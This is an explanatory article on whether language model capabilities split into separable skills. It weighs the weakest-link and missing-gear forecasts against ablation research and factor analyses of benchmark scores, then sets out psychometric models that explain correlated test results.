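# Whether neural network capabilities decompose into separable skills

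## The assumption behind the missing-skill argument

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Programmers leave the choice of these numbers to a training procedure, which starts from random values and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs come close to the examples in its training data. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text in this way. In the process they gain abilities that nobody programmed individually, such as translation and writing computer code.

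People usually describe a model by listing what it can do. A skill is an ability to do one kind of task, such as adding long numbers. A capability is broader, such as mathematics, and may draw on many skills. Developers measure both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scores are uneven, often in strange ways. In 2023 Ethan Mollick, a management professor, and several co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" for this unevenness. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* (2025), Mollick was still asking how a model could be superhuman at medical diagnosis and bad at running a vending machine.

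When a model's test scores are uneven, it is easy to think of the model as a toolbox with a tool missing. If trained networks are like that, developers could add a missing skill, or remove a dangerous one, without affecting the rest. Otherwise, much of the talk about what AI "lacks" describes test results and tells us little about the network itself.

### The weakest-link argument

The toolbox picture supports a well-known forecast about valuable jobs that need several skills. A model that has all but one of the skills will be nearly useless for such a job, however good it is at the rest. Once somebody supplies the last skill, performance will jump because the others were already in place. Mollick states the premise: "A system is only as functional as its worst components." The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electrical systems, called the one problem that holds back a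 whole system a "reverse salient", and Mollick applies the term to AI.

Mollick's main example is slide decks. For over a year, language models had been able to read a source and pick out what belonged on each slide, but the slides looked dull because the models had to build them by writing code. In late 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw a whole slide as a picture with legible words, and this single fix made the decks much better at once. But as Mollick describes the product, it joins a language model to an image model, so the drawing could improve without any change in the summarising. The example supports the argument for systems with separate components, but it cannot show that skills inside one network behave the same way.

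Another of Mollick's cases has a similar problem. A team used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are large syntheses of medical studies, in two days. The traditional method would have taken about twelve work-years. A human still had to step in because the model could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but they were enough to prevent full automation. However, they reflect a lack of access to files and email rather than a missing skill.

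The research group AI Impacts gives a more careful version of the argument under the heading "uneven skills" in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) The group argues that a system needs a minimum level of every skill a task involves before it can replace a person at that task. Skills improve at different rates, so by the time the slowest reaches its minimum, others will be far above the human level. Once the slowest skill is good enough for the system to be used, performance can leap in the skills that were ready earlier. For example, a self-driving car that is finally safe enough for all conditions might be vastly better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could leap when such cars become common.

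AI Impacts described this argument without accepting it. If it were right, similar leaps should follow whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, but the group had verified only about five cases in which a technology gained more than ten years of normal progress in one advance. People also rarely have to replace a human all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for example, so self-driving cars will bring no sudden gain in navigation. The group conceded that this reply does not work for every aspect of performance, since a computer's speed doesn't help while a human still has to steer. Both replies are about how societies adopt technology, and neither addresses whether noticing bicycles can improve separately from other skills inside a trained network.

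### The missing gear

In a closely related argument, the last missing piece might be small. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, defines a missing gear as a minor final step in building advanced AI that still produces a discontinuity. The page contrasts this with a "secret sauce", which would be a large conceptual breakthrough, and with "payoff thresholds", where the AI becomes useful once it passes some line. AI Impacts illustrates thresholds with boats, which improve steadily until one can reach the next island. The earlier boats weren't missing a part, so a threshold alone is not evidence of a missing gear.

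The image of a missing gear goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), an imagined debate over why humans might pull so far ahead of chimpanzees. One character suggests that perhaps "a single missing gear spells the difference between walking and flying". Other guesses include feedback loops and compound interest on learning, and the character admits that the possibilities are hard to untangle. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky holds the missing-gear view, and *Missing gear for intelligence* collects passages that point both ways. In one, Yudkowsky remarks that removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass may reduce its performance by far more than 2%.

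Elsewhere on the same page, Yudkowsky objects to the metaphor. A gear can be literally missing only from a machine that somebody built around it, and evolution never builds a machine around a part that doesn't exist yet. The objection seems to apply to neural networks too. Training adjusts the parameters together to improve performance given what the network can currently do, and nothing in that process would shape existing parts to fit one that has yet to appear.

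The evidence for a missing gear also tends to point to a general improvement rather than a missing skill. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes the writer Wei Dai, who argues that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have been built much like any professor's and could not have contained separate improvements to many different modules. Dai speculates that a few design tweaks might therefore produce a similar gain in AI. That may be right, but a tweak that makes someone better at everything does not add a separate skill. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares face the same difficulty in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that any of a dozen factors could be the "missing piece", but they also point out that humans have no special engineering module that chimpanzees lack, and that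 the main anatomical difference is a brain three or four times larger.

Recently, the skill most often named as missing has been continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. In a June 2025 post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models could not build up context on the job as an employee does, and that solving this would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" (Patel, 2025). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that the gap was a major bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In a reply to Patel's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about the kind of gap it was, arguing that models were worse than people at checking their own work and at learning from few examples, but that these were differences of degree and were shrinking.

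Patel has since moved some way towards that view. A December 2025 post, quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, compares continual learning to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from material in the prompt. GPT-3 had a crude form of this ability in 2020, and developers are still improving it. Patel expected continual learning to develop similarly, perhaps taking another five to ten years to reach human level, without runaway gains for the first company to make progress. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel still treats continual learning as missing, and as necessary for AI to do whole jobs.

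### What both arguments assume

Suppose a job has ten steps, each step requires a different skill, and failing any step ruins the job. If failures are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of the ten success rates. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on nine steps and 5% of the time on the tenth will finish about 4.6% of its jobs. If its success rate on the tenth step rises to 99%, it will finish about 90% of them. This is the strongest case for the weakest-link argument, but even here the completion rate jumps only as suddenly as the tenth skill improves. When the model succeeds on the tenth step 50% of the time, it finishes about 46% of its jobs.

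A model that succeeds 74% of the time on every step finishes about 4.9% of its jobs, which is close to the first model's rate, but none of its steps is weaker than the others. Raising any single step to 99% increases the completion rate only to 6.6%, so a large gain requires broad improvement.

So we can't tell from a model's failure at a job which situation it is in. The forecast of a jump depends on nine skills being able to be high while the tenth stays low, and on someone being able to raise the tenth without lowering the others. Neither condition follows from people having separate names for the ten skills.

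"Separable" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. Two abilities are separable in scores if they vary independently across models, so that a model's coding score doesn't help predict its translation score. When scores rise and fall together, a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, may account for much of the pattern. Abilities are separable in parts if researchers can remove part of the network so that one fails while the other still works. They are separable in training if a network can learn or improve one without changing the other.

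Running and swimming are separable in one sense but not in two others. Across a town, people who run well will mostly be better swimmers than people who get out of breath on the stairs, so the two skills are not separable in scores. They are separable in parts, because a shoulder injury can stop someone swimming without affecting their running. They are not separable in training, because a winter of swimming strengthens the heart and lungs and makes the same person a better runner in spring. The answers can also depend on who is tested. If the group includes only club swimmers and club runners, the link between the two scores may vanish or even reverse, though nobody's body works any differently. The injury result depends on which part is injured, since a heart problem would impair both skills.

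The weakest-link argument depends on separability in scores, at least for the model in question, and separability in training. It does not strictly depend on separability in parts, although the word "gear" suggests it. AI companies act as if skills are separable in training to some degree. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes them "baking in" skills, with a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for web browsing or for financial modelling in Excel. This is evidence that practice adds skills, but it does not show how that practice affects the rest of the model.

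### The parts of a network

Whether a network separates into parts depends on what counts as a part. The smallest candidates are the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion and GPT-3 has 175 billion, according to If Anyone Builds It. A network computes in layers, each of which takes in numbers from earlier layers and passes new ones on. Layers contain neurons. A neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by parameters, and outputs a single number, its activation. Most current language models use a design from 2017, the transformer, which also has attention heads. These move information between positions in the text, for example from a name to a later pronoun that refers to it.

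Engineers can count these units and switch them off, but the units do not correspond neatly to what a person would call a skill. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated inputs, according to the review of earlier work in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025). Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that stands for one thing, such as French text or a date. A circuit is a set of features together with the computation that produces some of them from others.

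One proposed reason for the mismatch between neurons and features is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. In a layer with only two neurons, activity is a point on a plane, and two features can have directions at right angles to each other, so that neither interferes with the other. A third feature's direction cannot be at right angles to both, so it interferes with at least one of them. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but the same interference occurs if the network needs to represent more features than that.

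The standard way to test what part of a network does is to ablate it, which means switching it off or replacing its output with something uninformative, and see what the network does worse. Michaud and colleagues measure the network's average error on a task with and without a neuron, and use the size of the difference as the neuron's ablation score for that task. Superposition makes these scores harder to interpret. If removing a neuron impairs two abilities, they may share a mechanism, or they may have separate mechanisms that both use that neuron.

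### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether developers could make small specialist models, such as a coding assistant that knows nothing about Roman history. They end with two possible explanations for a model's generality. The model may have learned a large and varied collection of circuits, each specific to a task, or its intelligence may come from a single algorithm that it applies to everything. They argue that in the first case it should be possible in principle to move the relevant circuits into a smaller network and get a competent specialist. In the second case, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to make at all.

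The two extremes also differ in what they imply about a missing skill. If a network is a collection of circuits, a model that fails at one step of a job, like the one with nine steps at 99%, may simply lack the circuit for that step, and more practice could supply it. If one algorithm underlies everything, a low score at one step would mean that the algorithm is too weak for that step or that it lacks some particular knowledge. Training on that step alone would help only if the problem is missing knowledge. Intermediate positions are also possible, such as task-specific circuits that rely on simpler circuits shared by many tasks.

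Everyday facts about AI do not settle whether capabilities are separable. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent system in any particular domain today is usually a general one. A single algorithm would explain this, but so would many circuits that share parts. They also observe that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad corpus of text, so at least some valuable abilities can develop without the rest. Their own experiments count against the simplest version of the separable-skills view, because the skills they studied were often not confined to components that they could cleanly remove, but circuits that overlap in the same neurons would also produce that result.

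## What correlated benchmark scores show

On public leaderboards, a model's score on one benchmark is a fairly good guide to its scores on others, so at first sight abilities do not look separable in these scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks, using the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, were only a little more correlated (0.79) than pairs from different categories (0.68).

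That small gap is hard to explain on the toolbox picture, but part of the agreement comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Its sample for one benchmark runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. It therefore matters how much of the pattern remains after controlling for release date and model size, and whether what remains is one pattern or several.

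### How factor analysis works

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study human test results. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor influenced all the scores. Applied to AI, factor analysis treats models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Because benchmarks use different scales, the analyst standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A score of 0 then means average for this group of models, and a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average. Standardising removes the absolute level of the scores, so the results describe only differences between models. If every model fails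 a benchmark completely, that column has no spread and the analyst has to drop it, so a skill that all current models lack would not appear in the results.

The next step is to compute the correlation matrix, which contains the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. Suppose there are three benchmarks and each pair correlates at 0.8. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. In this example, the three weights are equal. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of 3 (one for each benchmark) plus 6 × 0.8 for the correlations, or 7.8. Scaling the weights divides this by 3 to give 2.6, which is the first eigenvalue of the matrix.

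The eigenvalues always add up to the number of benchmarks, so the first component accounts for 2.6 out of 3, or 87% of the variance. The other two eigenvalues are 0.2 each and belong to contrasts between benchmarks, such as the first score minus the second. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, all three eigenvalues would be 1 and each component would account for a third of the variance.

A benchmark's loading is its correlation with a component or factor, at least when the factors are independent of each other. Each benchmark in the example has a loading of 0.93 on the first component, which accounts for 87% of the total variance. Factor analysis in the strict sense separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance unique to each. A single factor with loadings of 0.89 reproduces the example's correlations, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. This factor accounts for 80% of the total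 variance and 100% of the shared variance. Researchers could correctly report 87%, 80% or 100% for the same table, so published percentages are often not comparable.

### How many factors to keep

Real tables always have some smaller eigenvalues also, and the analyst has to decide which of them are meaningful. The Kaiser rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should explain more variance than a single benchmark does.

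Chance alone can produce eigenvalues above 1, because in a small sample some unrelated benchmarks will happen to correlate. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, allows for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding random ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) includes a case where the two rules disagree. With six benchmarks and only nine models, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, which met the Kaiser rule but fell below the chance cutoff of 1.92, so parallel analysis kept just one factor.

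Both rules can also miss real structure. For example, two coding benchmarks and two translation benchmarks might correlate at 0.8 within each kind and 0.5 across kinds, in which case coding and translation are partly distinct. The eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so under either rule an analyst would keep one factor and might conclude that all four benchmarks measure a single ability.

### The first results

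Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied the method to 29 language models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They kept three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, this solution fell short of the usual standards of statistical fit, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models. The factors were not independent, since comprehension, the most important one, correlated at 0.51 with reasoning. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's parameter count.

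A year later, Ilić and Gignac analysed a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 openly available models, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and used scores from twelve tests. They first grouped the tests by categories from a leading theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but these categories did not fit the scores acceptably. They got a better fit with one general factor, which had an average loading of 0.81 and explained about 66% of the variance, plus a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

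### Allowing for size and age

A general factor might mostly measure model size. Kearns tested this with 4,395 open models and nineteen subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles chosen because no early language model beat the average person on them. The correlation between subtasks averaged 0.64. It was 0.93 for two tasks about recalling facts from lists, but only 0.11 between judging statements about sports and working out who is lying.

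For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score to measure how much better or worse the model does than expected for its size. These differences had an average correlation of 0.48 between subtasks, though the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between subtasks, but most of it remains after adjusting for size. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a possible 19, which is still about half the variance.

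Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is an illusion produced by scale. The main evidence compares two models of the scores. In the ordinary model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In a model that included parameter count and allowed for the S-shaped relation between ability and score, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But Kearns also ran a model with the S-shaped relation and no parameter count, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor split because of the S-shaped relation, and adding parameter count made almost no further difference.

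Companies now rarely publish the parameter counts of their best models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release date instead. The data came from the 6 July 2026 version of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests every model itself under the same conditions. Zhu chose twelve benchmarks, eight of which cover areas such as graduate-level science, scientific programming and following instructions. The other four, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (tasks done by typing commands into a computer), and two tests of customer-service agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The main analysis used the 96 leaderboard entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The same model can have more than one entry, with different reasoning settings.

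Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, with numerical thresholds, before collecting the scores. Two of them failed, at least in part.

The first hypothesis, that one factor would hold more than half of the shared variance, was clearly supported. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, above the chance cutoff of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its cutoff of 1.57, so parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule both retained a single factor. A single factor holds all the shared variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to measure dominance, and the first held 74.5%. That percentage is rather unstable. It rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept one entry per model, and to 91.8% after an adjustment for scores being limited to between 0 and 100%. A broadly similar adjustment had broken up the dominant factor in Kearns's data.

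The second hypothesis had two parts. Zhu expected the dominant factor to follow release date, and it did, with the date accounting for about half of the differences between models on that factor. Zhu also expected that removing the time trend from every benchmark would lower the factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, and Zhu recorded a failure. The uncertainty matters more than the 0.1-point miss, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, which is compatible with no drop and with one twice as large. Zhu also discloses that the 15-point threshold was based on a misreading of Kearns's results.

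Krakauer removed the time trend from a smaller table of nineteen models and five benchmarks and got a similar result. The first component's share of the total variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. So models that score well for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others. This is better evidence of a general factor than the raw correlations, because the field's steady improvement can't explain it. The pattern could still have many causes, such as a shared mechanism or some companies spending more on everything.

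Zhu's third hypothesis, that doing paid work is a distinct capability, was the closest to the toolbox picture. If it were right, the four economic benchmarks should form their own factor once the time trend is removed, but parallel analysis again retained only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. So did a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and a general knowledge test that penalizes made-up answers. The three factors were also strongly related, with two of the correlations at 0.67 and 0.72. These benchmarks may share a cluster of practical, agent-like abilities, but if so, it varies largely in step with the other abilities measured.

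### Whether reasoning models broke the pattern

Krakauer argues that models have recently begun to specialise, based on published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025, divided into periods. Four benchmarks had enough data to compare: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Between March 2023 and March 2024, when companies were mostly building larger models in the same way, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance. Between April and September 2024 it accounted for 80%. The share then fell to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

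The last period, however, contains only four models. Krakauer says this is too few for a statistical test and calls the second factor suggestive. Krakauer gives the second eigenvalue as 1.88, but it would be about 1.4 on the scale used for the other studies. On that scale, the eigenvalues of four benchmarks must add up to 4, and a first component with 64% of the variance leaves only 1.44 for all the others. In the previous period, which had seven models, the second eigenvalue had to exceed about 1.5 to count as a factor under parallel analysis, which sets the cutoff using random data. With four models, the cutoff would be higher.

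The drop from 92% to 80% is based on eight models in one period and seven in the next. The first period lasted thirteen months and the second only six, and by Krakauer's own estimate MATH scores were rising by 34 percentage points a year. A longer period mixes weaker and stronger models, which pushes correlations up, so the passage of time may explain part of the drop, though Krakauer argues that it cannot because models within each period appeared so close together. The later models were also approaching the maximum score on some of these benchmarks, and once scores bunch near the top, small chance differences determine the ranking.

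Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the first component from the nineteen models' scores and correlating what was left. Most of the correlations were now negative, which Krakauer takes as evidence of a trade-off between abilities, but the method makes negative values almost unavoidable. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on another. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. MATH still paired with a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K with HumanEval, so difficult reasoning and routine execution may differ a little. But with the time trend removed and the general factor left in, even the science questions and GSM8K correlated at +0.47, which does not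 fit well with a trade-off.

In larger and later samples, one dimension still explains most of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance and had loadings above 0.76 on every benchmark. In Zhu's data from July 2026, well after reasoning models had become common, the first component explained 79%. Neither study tracks the same benchmarks over time, so this share may have declined modestly since 2023.

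### Why the studies count different numbers of factors

In contrast to these one-factor results, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight factors, which it calls skills, from tests of 60 models on 44 tasks. Two language models helped name the factors by summarising the tasks with the highest loadings. The skills include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist question answering, and social and ethical judgement. The factors did not always match the usual task categories. Two question-answering benchmarks loaded on different factors, and a summarisation task shared a factor with mathematics, perhaps because both require exactness.

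| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of structures proposed in advance | 2, one of them general |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
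| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule used to choose the number of factors. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule and also required the factors to cover 85% of the variance. They did not report a parallel analysis. Zhu's table would need two factors to meet the 85% requirement, since the first component covers 79% of the variance and the second about 8%. Zhu also tried a statistical criterion that counts any improvement in fit in a factor's favour, which gave four factors. The same scores can therefore support one, two or four factors.

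But the rule can't be the full explanation, because Kearns kept five factors under parallel analysis. The number of models matters too. With thousands of models, chance correlations are tiny, so the cutoff is low and even a minor pattern can pass, though it might not with only 96 models. A study that finds one factor in a small sample may have had too few models to detect a second.

The number of tests has an even more direct effect. In the imaginary example of coding and translation benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 0.8. Adding a third benchmark of each kind, with the same correlations as before, raises it to 1.1, so the Kaiser rule now counts two factors although nothing about the models has changed. The rule's threshold, an eigenvalue of 1, represents 20% of the variance in a set of five benchmarks but only 2.3% in a set of 44. Zhu's second component, which explained 8% of the variance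 and failed the Kaiser rule, would have passed easily with the same share in a set of 44. Maimon and colleagues included many closely related tasks, among them several reading-comprehension tests, and each such cluster can produce a separate factor.

Finally, analysts can divide the same shared variance in more than one way. After choosing the number of factors, they can rotate them, which means describing the same space with different axes. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their factors were uncorrelated. Zhu explains that this assumption spreads any general ability across all the factors, so none of them can look dominant. Zhu let the factors correlate and found a strong general pattern in the correlations between them. Finding eight uncorrelated factors in one study is therefore not evidence against a general factor in another.

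Maimon and colleagues checked that their result was stable. Leaving out a random 30% of the models rotated the axes by less than 14 degrees, and leaving out any single task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. This suggests that the eight-factor description does not depend on a few models or tasks. However, it still reflects a chosen level of detail, and they do not claim that eight is the only correct number. Some of the factors are also weak. The highest loading on social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so the factor accounts for about 14% of the variance in the task most closely tied to it.

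### Predicting a benchmark from the others

Because the number of factors depends so much on method, it may be more useful to ask how well a model's other scores predict its score on a given benchmark. Answering this doesn't require deciding how many factors are real, and the answer bears directly on whether a model can be weak in one skill while strong in the rest.

To test a fourth hypothesis, about prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark and summarised the other eleven in two ways, as a plain average and as scores on three factors. Zhu then fitted a formula to four-fifths of the models, used it to predict the hidden scores of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every model had a prediction. Each time, Zhu recalculated the factors without the models to be predicted, so that no information from the answers could leak into the predictions.

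The plain average already explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors raised this to 81%. They reduced squared error on the standardised scale by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for τ²-Bench. The hypothesis passed by Zhu's criterion because more than one factor helps to predict the economic benchmarks, even though they form no factor of their own. These results are compatible because a pattern can be too small to pass a test for a new factor and still improve a forecast slightly. The improvement is not specific to paid work, since the three factors also helped to predict seven of the eight other benchmarks.

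However, the result depends on the type of formula. The three factors improved predictions with two linear methods, which add up the inputs with fixed weights. With two methods based on decision trees, which split the models into groups by a series of yes-or-no rules, the factors made predictions worse on all four economic benchmarks. Squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18, several times more than it fell under the linear methods. Zhu argues that the linear results deserve more weight because the tree methods predicted less accurately in both conditions and tend to perform poorly with extra inputs when there are only 96 models. That is a reasonable defence, but the plan had not specified a method, so Zhu chose which result to put first after seeing both. Closely related benchmarks also helped the predictions. When Terminal-Bench was hidden, for example, its harder version was still among the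 other eleven. Zhu did not try the more demanding test of hiding all the economic benchmarks at once.

Scores on a test unlike the others can be much harder to predict. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, which asks test-takers to choose the missing piece of a grid of patterns. Performance on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, though only six models had scores on both. These samples are tiny, but the results are consistent with the idea that scores on standard benchmarks may correlate so strongly partly because those benchmarks leave out the abilities on which models differ most.

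Even among familiar benchmarks, some models depart from the pattern. Zhu's best predictions of GDPval scores explained 88% of the variance, but a version of Grok 4.3 with its reasoning switched off scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, more than three times the typical error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that fell furthest below theirs. The weakest-link argument depends on shortfalls like these, where a model is noticeably worse at one kind of work than its other scores would suggest. They do occur, but for most models in the sample, the other benchmarks predicted the GDPval score closely.

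## What a general factor can and cannot prove

Test scores can correlate this strongly even when test-takers have thousands of unrelated skills and no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point in 1916, in response to Spearman's general factor. Such predictable scores therefore don't prove that one underlying ability drives them all, though that is the obvious explanation.

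### Tests that share small units

Thomson imagined the mind as a large collection of small units, or "bonds". Each test uses some of them, and in the version *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes, every unit is equally likely to be included. A person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in the units it uses. The units are independent, so being strong in one doesn't make a person more likely to be strong in another.

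Suppose there are N units, and the strength of each has a variance of 1 across test-takers. The first test uses a share p₁ of the units. Variances of independent quantities add up, so scores on this test have a variance of Np₁. The second test uses a share p₂, which gives a variance of Np₂. Since both tests draw their units at random, they have about Np₁p₂ units in common. Only the shared units make the two scores vary together, and each adds 1 to the covariance, so the covariance is Np₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

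r = Np₁p₂ / √(Np₁ × Np₂) = √(p₁p₂)

The expected correlation between two tests depends on the fraction of units each test uses, not on the total number of units. If each test draws 800 of 1,000 units at random, two tests share about 640 units and correlate at about 640/800, or 0.8. The correlation varies little from one pair of tests to another, because two such tests will almost always share between 625 and 655 units.

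Three tests built this way have the same correlations as the three imaginary benchmarks in the previous section. The match is exact because both explanations give the correlation between two tests as a product. If a single ability causes all the scores, the correlation is the product of the tests' loadings. In Thomson's formula, it is the product of √p₁ and √p₂, and √0.8 is 0.89, the loading that a single factor needed in the earlier example. Nobody could tell the two explanations apart using only the correlations.

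How plausible this is for language models depends on what the units are. Kearns's nineteen puzzles had an average correlation of 0.64, so a typical puzzle would have to use about 64% of all the units on which models differ. That is hard to believe if the units are things like facts about Roman history, which most tests never touch, but easier to believe if they are small operations that almost any text task needs, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Purely random draws also can't produce clusters of related tests, but van der Maas and colleagues (2017) report in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn generalised the model in 2009 to allow for several factors. They add that the correlations would disappear if each test measured just one thing, but that such tests appear impossible to make.

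In Thomson's model, the units are separable, since each can be strong or weak regardless of the others, but the skills that people name and test are not. If a developer raised every unit used by the first test by the same amount, scores on the second would rise by 80% as much. If one unit were missing, scores on most tests would fall very slightly. A model of this kind could have a strong general factor and thousands of independent parts, but supplying one missing part would never cause a jump in scores.

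### A shared bottleneck

There are no jumps because Thomson assumed that the units add up. In 2016, Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory, which changes that assumption. They distinguish general "executive" processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, from specific ones, such as mentally rotating a shape. Many kinds of tests use the executive processes, while each specific process matters for only one kind.

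In their model, a strong process can make up for a weak one only if both are of the same kind. Someone solving a shape puzzle must succeed at both the spatial part and the executive part, so the two probabilities multiply. A person with a 95% chance on the spatial part and a 50% chance on the executive part solves 47.5% of the puzzles. They will also do badly at verbal and numerical problems, because those need the executive processes too. Across many people, this produces positive correlations between all the tests, although no single ability accounts for all of them.

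This is a weakest-link theory in which many tasks share the same weak link. If language models had such a bottleneck, perhaps in keeping track of a goal over a long task, fixing it could produce a sudden gain across many kinds of work. A general factor in the scores is therefore compatible with a missing ability, if most tests need that ability.

### Abilities that help each other grow

A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities support each other's growth, so the tests need not share anything. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from explanations, and better reasoning makes it easier to guess what a new word means. Van der Maas and several co-authors proposed this in 2006, adapting equations that ecologists use for interacting species. In their model, each ability has its own limit, which it would reach if it developed alone, and the limits for different abilities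 are independent across people.

In the simplest case there are two abilities with limits K₁ and K₂. Growth stops when the first reaches the level x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and the second reaches x₂ = K₂ + mx₁, where m is the strength of the help. Solving these equations gives

x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂) / (1 − m²)

and the same expression for x₂ with the limits swapped. Each final level now depends on both limits, so the abilities are correlated even though the limits are not. If the limits vary equally, the correlation is 2m / (1 + m²), and m = 0.5 gives 0.8 again. With ten abilities that all help each other, m needs to be only about 0.09. In less tidy versions, as *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* explains, many pairs of abilities have no direct effect on each other and the help may go in one direction only.

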